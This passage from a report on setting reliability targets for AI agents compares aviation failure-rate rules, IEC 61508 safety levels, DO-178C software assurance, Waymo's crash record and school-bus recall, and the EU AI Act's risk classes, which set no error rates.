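Sassofia (2024), a training firm that reproduces the European guidance, describes the figure of 100 failure conditions as an arbitrary assumption. One in a billion is each condition's share of the total allowed accident rate, so it would have been one in 10 billion if the regulators had assumed 1,000 conditions. The FAA has kept the values because aircraft designed to them have had an acceptable safety record. It does not treat them as goals for the accident rate, and it will not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

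No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and this rule takes priority over the numerical limit. Designers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight. They reach one in a billion by designing the aircraft so that only a combination of failures can cause a catastrophe. For example, if the main part fails once in a million hours and its backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed, the aircraft loses both about once in a billion hours.

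This multiplication works only if the two failures are independent. If the maker cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts the set as a single failure. Two identical computers with a design mistake therefore do not back each other up against it.

### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Factories and chemical plants use a similar scale from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. A typical safety function closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* distinguishes what such a function must do from its safety integrity, which is the probability that it will do it. The standard defines each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs) in two ways.

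| Level | Functions needed at most once a year: dangerous failures per demand | Functions needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

SIL 4 is easy to misquote. It requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands, as the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs also states in its guide. One in 100,000 is the lowest failure rate in the SIL 4 range, and the figures around one in a billion are per hour rather than per demand.

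The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours (8,760). At one demand a year, a failure chance of 1 in 10,000 per demand equals about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, close to the SIL 4 limit in the other column.

The choice of column greatly changes the requirement for an agent. The refund agent from the first section handles 10,000 requests a day, so a failure rate just under 1 in 10,000 per request would appear to meet SIL 4 but still produce almost one failure a day. On the hourly scale, even SIL 1 allows only one dangerous failure in about 11 years. At 417 requests an hour, the agent would have to fail on fewer than one request in 40 million to meet that limit. Few wrong refunds are dangerous in the standard's sense, but anyone who borrows a SIL figure for an agent has to say which column it came from.

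Under the standard, engineers add the hourly dangerous failure rates of all the parts in a safety function, and the sum must stay within the limit, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* explains. If a sensor, a controller and a valve each fail dangerously 4 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, each part is within the SIL 3 limit, but the sum of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ meets only SIL 2.

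Adding the separate chances that each part will fail never understates the chance that at least one will, even when failures are not independent. Multiplying the failure rates of a part and its backup can understate the chance that both fail if their failures are not independent. A limit on an agent's failure rate for a whole task can therefore be divided among the steps without assuming independence, as long as each step's error rate is measured under the conditions it will meet in the chain. Claiming that a second agent will catch the first one's mistakes requires much more evidence.

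A device needs more than a low failure rate to qualify for a SIL. ABB, which makes industrial control systems, also lists constraints on the hardware's architecture and a requirement called systematic capability, which concerns how the engineers designed the device. Software falls under systematic capability.

### Why software has assurance levels instead of failure rates

Aviation authorities do not apply the one-in-a-billion target to software, which people who propose it for AI often miss. A pump wears out at an unpredictable moment, but engineers can estimate how often that happens from the record of similar pumps. A software bug is present from the first day in every aircraft with that software, and it shows up whenever the triggering input arrives.

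The FAA classes such a bug as a development error, which may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. It accepts that nobody can test every possible state of a complex system, so manufacturers can instead use development assurance, a planned set of activities meant to give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. This work must be more rigorous when a malfunction could have more severe effects.

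The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which has five levels. Level A is for software whose errors could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition. Levels B, C and D are for hazardous, major and minor failure conditions, and level E is for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none. The objectives include tracing each requirement to the code and tests that cover it, controlling changes and, at the higher levels, having some checks done by someone who did not write the item.

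The testing rules get stricter from level C to level A. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the software raises the spoilers if the wheels are turning and the throttle is idle. Level A requires one pair of tests in which only the wheel signal changes and the result changes with it, and another pair for the throttle.

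None of these levels corresponds to a failure rate. Level A software has been through the most demanding process, but nobody has shown that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

### How long a test would take

If a regulator did want proof that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, the rule of three gives the test length: 3 billion hours without a failure for 95% confidence, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would need 342 years, and any change to the program would restart the count.

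In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument at NASA with a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average wait for a failure is 1.14 million years with one copy of the software running and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

They also examined a possible shortcut, fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

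Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by calculating how likely a system with no recorded failures is to keep running without one. If an assessor initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible and then observes T hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is T/(T + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

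Butler and Finelli's argument does not rule out measuring software reliability in general, because it concerns rates below about one failure in 10 million hours. An agent that needs 99.9% reliability has a far less demanding target. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are unlikely to require this number, so a team that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

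Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely but run quickly in tests. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their target falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They set the exception aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, but it is relevant to agents. Three billion test refunds at one minute each would take 10,000 copies of the refund agent about 208 days, which is expensive but conceivable.

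Checking the results would be harder. At five minutes each, as in the first section, people would need 250 million hours. Butler and Finelli pointed out that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it.

Development assurance doesn't prove such a low failure rate either. It gives reasons to expect few errors, and aircraft built this way have a good safety record, but engineers rely on judgment to link the process to a failure rate. Butler and Finelli concede that no experiment can show which way of building software works best at these reliability levels.

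### What regulators propose for machine learning

Machine learning makes development assurance harder because a trained model has no line of code for each requirement. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that such a system's behaviour depends heavily on its data and may be difficult to specify fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones, the method developers use for conventional software.

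EASA responds by extending the process to the data and the training. Developers must state the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, show that their data represent those conditions, test how robust the model is to changes, and monitor it in use. The effort required rises with the safety risk and with how much people rely on the output. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces.

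Aviation's rules for AI are unfinished. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) quotes the agency as wanting to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

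EASA also sorts AI by its relationship to the people using it. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems act under human oversight, and level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention in real time. Most agents (as this report uses the term) that act unattended would be level 3. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that covers this level for the first time, along with reinforcement learning, and took comments until August. Developers still have to work out much of the method themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives without regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them.

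The US FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stops training before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. It proposes starting with low-risk applications and building on existing safety practice. Learned AI fits that practice better because the version in service is the same one that engineers assessed.

### What carries over to an AI agent

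The Concorde method of dividing up an overall risk limit works for agents, but with different numbers. In the first section, the shop wanted the chance of losing more than $1 million in a year to stay below one in 10,000. If its managers can think of ten ways for that to happen, each is allowed a chance of one in 100,000 a year, or about one in 365 billion per refund at 3.65 million refunds a year.

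No test of the agent could confirm such a rate. The shop can still meet the limit with a payment cap like the one in the first section, because engineers can review and test a short piece of code far more thoroughly than a language model. DO-178C-style methods are useful for the tools and permissions around the agent.

The ban on single failures also applies well to AI agents. Under it, a designer assumes that the agent will make the worst mistake it can on the next task, and then asks what would stop the damage. A second agent running on the same model is a weak safeguard, since both may misread the same policy. Even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent.

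Hardware failure rates are a poor model for the agent itself, because its mistakes cluster around particular requests and some people will look for those requests. The FAA's analysis covers external events such as lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage. But a fraudster who finds a message that tricks the refund agent can send it a thousand times.

Aviation's treatment of human backup is the part of its approach to copy most cautiously. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate how often crews make mistakes. If a warning is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, an aircraft maker may assume in its analysis that the pilots will respond correctly. That assumption can fail even with trained pilots. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acting on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose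 down. The crews did not respond as Boeing's safety assessment had assumed. Congress later told the FAA to have makers document the pilot response times they rely on.

People who review an agent's work, like the radiologists in the first section, often get no warning that something is wrong. EASA now tells regulators that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operation. An organisation can test this for an agent by planting known errors in its work and counting how many the reviewers catch.

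## Self-driving cars and the human driver as the standard

While aviation authorities limit failures per flight hour, regulators of self-driving cars mostly ask for a comparison with a human driver. These cars have the largest public safety record of any AI system that acts on its own, partly because US operators must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

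### Four standards and the limits they give

The simplest standard is the average driver. Where Waymo operates, human-driven cars have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a self-driving car with a lower rate is safer than average. But the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a self-driving car with three injury crashes per million miles would pass in San Francisco and fail in Phoenix.

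The average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 therefore refers to "careful and competent human drivers", which is a stricter standard. Suppose that impaired or distracted people drive 10% of all miles and crash ten times as often as careful drivers. The average rate is then 1.9 times the careful drivers' rate, so using careful drivers as the standard lowers the limit from 3.77 to 1.98.

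A third standard, often called positive risk balance, requires total injuries to fall once the cars are on the road. This is also an aim of the Act. Total injuries depend on how far the cars drive and whose driving they replace. Robotaxis travel empty between riders, and some riders would otherwise have taken a train. If 100 miles of average human driving become 125 robotaxi miles, the limit is 3.77 ÷ 1.25, or 3.02. If the robotaxis mostly take drunk people home, the limit could be far above 3.77.

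The fourth standard is the absence of unreasonable risk. No single number defines it, because a developer has to consider each hazard separately and show that the residual risk (what remains after all protective measures) is acceptable. A car that is much safer than average can fail this standard if it has a known defect that its maker could easily fix.

| Standard | Limit in these examples, injury crashes per million miles |
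|---|---|
| Average driver | 3.77 |
| Careful and competent driver | 1.98 |
| Positive risk balance | 3.02 |
| No unreasonable risk | No single number |

The law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland considered another option, a human driver who does not cause an at-fault accident. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK government consultation, reports that everyone who responded to the two bodies wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

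### RAND's mileage calculation

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans die on the road at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three from the first section, showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse takes a death-free distance of

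n ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover the distance, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016).

The test is hard to pass, even for a safe car, because it allows no deaths involving the car. A car as safe as the average driver would have three deaths on average over that distance, and a 5% chance of none. A car ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time. One death raises the required distance to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

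Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. If H is the human rate and A is the car's lower rate, the distance needed to tell them apart at 95% confidence is roughly

n ≈ A × (1.645 / (H − A))².

Testing whether a car has 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, or 225 years for the same fleet. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this figure from the study. Even a test that long would miss a true 20% improvement about half the time by chance.

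Showing parity with human drivers takes fewer miles when the event being measured is more frequent. Police-reported injuries occur about 77 times per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without such an injury would be enough. Paddock told Automotive Fleet that, as of 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not establish the safety of self-driving cars before the public started using them, and public use did come first. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance they estimated was necessary, but largely by running a taxi service, so other road users bore the risk while the evidence was still being collected.

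### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash in which its car made contact, whoever was at fault. It reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury, 82% fewer in which any airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The counts derived from the published reductions are about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 for human drivers, and three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58.

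The company calculates 95% confidence intervals by treating crashes as random events with a constant average rate. Applying this method to these counts, and ignoring the uncertainty in the human rate, gives a reduction of 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones. The range for serious crashes is wide because it is based on three crashes.

The improvement differs greatly between crash types:

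| Injury crashes | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. These include crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind, which a standard limited to at-fault accidents would not count. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 for human drivers, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

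The comparison also depends on whether a rate counts crashes or crashed vehicles. The US has 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's rate counts vehicles, so comparing it with 1.9 would make the company look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers as it is.

The human benchmark covers all passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, with more weight on the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also assumes that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. This correction favors the company, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

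Hawkins, a transportation journalist, reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, and it does have gaps. The comparison leaves out freeways, includes no cities with much snow, and cannot adjust for the time of day. A crash counts as serious only once a police report confirms the injury, so the three serious crashes exclude any cases still awaiting a report. If three more turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to about 90%. Waymo chose the method and publishes the results itself, but the crash reports are public and other researchers can repeat the analysis.

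The results also pool many versions of the software. Waymo correctly argues that splitting the miles would leave too few for each version, but the pooled average is weak evidence of how the version on the road today performs.

A comparison with careful drivers is harder to make, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo assesses its cars' collision avoidance against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but it cannot derive a crash rate from this comparison. Careful drivers would have to get into injury crashes 82% less often than average to match Waymo. In the example above, where careful drivers crash 47% less often, Waymo still has a much lower injury crash rate. Waymo also does better than people driving newer cars. In a study of insurance claims over about 25 million miles, it had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers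 overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

Waymo understates its case on positive risk balance. It argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. But because its service has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every mile of average human driving it replaced before injury crashes increased. The margin is smaller if the service replaces careful drivers or train journeys.

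### Whether the mileage supports a claim about deaths

Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. Its total of 271.3 million miles was 3.7 million short of RAND's 275 million. Its cars were already covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, so the fleet probably passed RAND's distance in July 2026.

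RAND's test requires driving that distance without a death, and the three serious crashes could include deaths. If none was fatal, Waymo's record comes very close to showing that it matches the national fatality rate. If all three were fatal, Waymo's rate would be about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly the national rate of deaths. The national figure is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes rural roads and freeways.

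Waymo's cars probably still kill fewer people than average drivers would, because serious crashes of all kinds are so much rarer. But this assumes that a similar share of serious crashes is fatal for both. In Waymo's own simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

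### The school-bus recall

In the US, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule. The company's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. A car would stop for the bus, then drive on because its software treated it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

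The filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. A fault like this hardly shows up in crash statistics, however many miles they cover. Even the citation rate looks small, at about one per 1.5 million miles if the fleet was still driving two million miles a week. The relevant rate is failures per encounter with a stopped school bus. If the cars met 1,200 such buses in those weeks, 12 citations would mean that they failed at 1% of them, and some violations may not have been cited. All 3,067 cars with the new release also shared the fault, so the failure could not have been predicted from an average over past years.

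NHTSA opened its investigation in October, after a Waymo car passed a school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving during school pickup and drop-off. NHTSA asked the company whether it had stopped, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo updated the software in all its cars by 17 November and filed the recall in December, but it refused to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

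Waymo said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. If so, the cars would meet an average-driver standard, but that standard is low here. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 in which six vehicles passed the same stopped bus. Only one of them was a Waymo, and a careful and competent driver would have waited.

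The January incident also had a different cause. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Fixing the August fault could not have prevented this, which is a reason to define the requirement by what the whole system does, including the people who help it.

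In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after the company said the fix was complete. Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Not every violation leads to a citation, so the lack of citations doesn't show that the problem is gone.

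NHTSA never named an acceptable rate of passing school buses. It demanded information, obtained a recall and is now checking the remedy. Two other recalls in 2026 went further. NHTSA's recall records show that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions before it had a permanent fix for software that could drive into standing water on faster roads, and that it restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways. Both restrictions serve the same purpose as the payment cap on the refund agent.

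### What the public asks for

When a previous UK government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents to its consultation supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a stricter standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one. People who answer consultations are not a representative sample of the public, so these percentages are weak evidence of how safe the public wants self-driving cars to be.

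BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, notes that the government also commissioned six workshops in three places, run by the consultancies DG Cities, Reed Mobility and DJS Research. Participants discussed what they understood by careful and competent driving and whether it was the right standard. They gave the standard moderate support, and more once they understood that it was stricter than average driving. They described good driving by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and rarely by crash rates. One participant suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

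In a separate survey by DG Cities, safety was not a priority for many respondents, but the company concluded that making the cars safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase support. This suggests some demand for a higher standard. It doesn't show a double standard towards machines, because people might also want human drivers to be safer. To test for that, researchers would have to show two groups the same crash rate and tell only one that the driver was a machine.

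A stricter standard does harm if it keeps cars off the road that are already safer than human drivers. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which deploying cars only slightly better than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. But RAND also warned in 2016 that the backlash from a crash by an unready car could stop the industry altogether.

### The latest UN and UK rules

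In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, which combine two of the standards. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a system must match or exceed a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must show that it poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, and must monitor and report how the cars perform in use. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while the Department for Transport gave early 2027 as the date for the regulation it plans to use.

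The rules set no maximum crash rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, says they rely on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Manufacturers have considerable freedom in how they make that argument. A proposal for the official guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they define a competent and careful driver, and would not presume any one approach to be better than another.

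This flexibility allows for different technologies and countries, but it also lets a company choose the limit for its own product. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) made that objection to similar draft EU rules, arguing that authorities should set acceptable safety levels.

The UK published its draft safety principles in the same month. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, they set the minimum at the level of careful and competent drivers, and the consultation closed on 9 September. The government expects the full framework by late 2027 (Beyond the Vote, 2026).

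The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon, crash rates vary by road and area, and some police data are unreliable. Collision figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a car on the road in the first place.

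The draft instead has ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as obeying traffic laws, responding to hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with vulnerable road users. A car should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any one group, so fewer injuries overall would not excuse more injuries to cyclists. Any comparison with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Examiners can assess much of this before a car enters service. The Dutch vehicle authority similarly defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

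The department assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as careful drivers do. This is plausible but unproven, since a machine may pass the same test as a person and then fail in situations no person would find difficult. An examiner would have caught the school-bus fault only by testing the August release with a stopped bus. The Act requires the government to assess self-driving cars' performance every year, but Waymo's fault appeared and reached the whole fleet within about a month.

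## The EU AI Act's risk classes, which set no error rates

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), covers artificial intelligence in almost every industry. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The Act sorts AI systems into risk classes, which determine the duties of a system's provider (the company that develops it and offers it under its own name) and its deployer (the organisation that uses it). Like the new UN rules for self-driving cars, the Act sets no maximum failure rate.

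### How the Act sorts AI systems

A system's class depends mainly on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Two systems built on the same model can therefore be in different classes.

| Class | Example | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm | Do not sell or use | February 2025 |
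| High-risk, listed uses (Annex III) | Ranking job applicants | Risk management, testing, declared accuracy, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, regulated products (Annex I) | A safety component of a lift | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | A customer service chatbot | Tell people they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| Everything else | Sorting a company's internal documents | Almost none | n/a |

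The European Commission's text of *Article 6* gives two ways for an AI system to be classed as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. The second is based on Annex III, which lists uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

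The high-risk duties do not apply directly to aircraft and cars, which are in a separate part of Annex I. Lawmakers must instead write equivalent requirements into the aviation and vehicle rules.

A system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. An agent that collects CVs into a folder might qualify. A system that profiles people never qualifies, and ranking applicants by their work history would usually involve profiling. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system.

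The refund agent from the first section would probably fall outside the high-risk class because Annex III does not list refunds. The shop would generally have to tell customers they were dealing with an AI system, but the Act would not limit how often the agent could get a refund wrong, even if one error could cost the shop $4 million. The high-risk class covers threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a purely commercial loss hardly counts. As *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes, systems outside the Act's categories remain mostly unregulated.

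### What a high-risk system has to achieve

Four articles deal most directly with reliability. The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires a provider to identify the risks that a system poses, including under foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The text does not specify who makes this judgment or what counts as acceptable. In practice the provider decides first, and a national authority may disagree later.

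Residual risk has to be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. This is better than a limit on the average, because a provider cannot use good results on routine cases to offset an unacceptable chance of a severe failure. The British regulators who certified Concorde also considered each failure separately, but they had a total accident rate to divide among the failures, which providers of AI systems do not have.

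Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose, and to finish testing before the system goes on the market or into use. This is nearly a reliability requirement, but the provider sets the thresholds.

Suppose two companies sell agents that screen job applicants. Before testing, one decides that its agent may wrongly reject at most 1% of qualified applicants, and the other sets its limit at 5%. By the rule of three, the first company needs about 300 qualified test applicants with no wrongful rejections, and the second needs about 60. An authority could object that 5% is too high for hiring, but it would have to supply its own justification because the Act sets no error rate.

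Article 15, in the European Commission's text, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout a system's life. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a German guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms. The Commission's text of *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the required level should reflect the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

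Article 13 requires providers to state in the instructions for use the accuracy they tested and that a deployer can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people.

A declared accuracy can mislead if the provider picks the wrong metric. If 20 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, an agent that rejects everyone is 98% accurate. An employer would learn far more from the share of qualified applicants that the agent rejects, which here is 100%.

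Even a sensible average error rate is a poor guide to how any one applicant will be judged. Equally accurate models can reach different decisions about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. Two screening agents that are each right about 90% of applicants could disagree about as many as 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different people, and the result for those applicants would depend on which agent the employer bought.

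Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and the provider must design the system to account for the risk that they trust it too much. The article sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. In the Kenyan clinics from the first section, clinicians stopped about 42% of the harmful recommendations, and it is unclear whether that would count as effective oversight.

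Article 14 comes closest to setting a number in its rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check adds little if the same blurred photograph misleads both people.

### Who is supposed to supply the numbers

The provider has the main responsibility, and for most uses in Annex III it also assesses its own compliance. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards. Once the EU has listed such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

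According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, but it covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. The standards on risk management and accuracy are still in development.

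These standards might not contain error rates either. A single accuracy standard has to cover exam grading, credit scoring and hiring, so it will more likely explain how to choose a metric and run a test. A general standard can still include numbers. IEC 61508 sets failure limits for four levels of safety function, and engineers work out which level each function needs. An AI standard could do the same for countable errors, such as wrongful rejections.

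Outside assessment bodies check some products before sale. Among the uses in Annex III, they currently assess only biometric systems, so an agent that screens applicants would not go to one. They have a larger role for products under Annex I, such as medical devices, which have their own reliability rules. Each body needs official approval for the types of AI it assesses. A new list of these types puts "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies that no other code covers. The assessors check whether a provider has met the Act's requirements, but the Act sets no error rate for them to use.

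### The new dates

Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council, which represents national governments, approved the law on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have started.

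The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, a delay of a year. The Omnibus's stated reasons include the late standards and the slow creation of national assessment systems. It did not change the wording of Articles 9, 13, 14 and 15.

A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. How long an agent stays exempt depends on what counts as a significant change. Developers often replace the underlying model several times a year, and a replacement can change which tasks the agent fails. If a replacement doesn't count as a significant change, the updated agent would remain exempt without anyone having tested it under the Act.

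The Omnibus also added a ban with similarly open wording. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. If a system wasn't built to do this but foreseeably could, its provider needs reasonable safeguards to "reliably prevent" such images. The law sets no maximum failure rate for these safeguards, though a provider could measure the rate by trying to get past them.

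### One agent in several classes

The Act does not define AI agents or treat them as a separate class. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers the Act's existing definitions enough to cover them. It calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that an agent's risk class depends on what people use it for, not how it works. An agent that screens CVs or ranks candidates is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, whatever its provider calls it. An agent that assesses a person's creditworthiness is also high-risk, because Annex III covers access to essential services. Booking flights is not a high-risk use.

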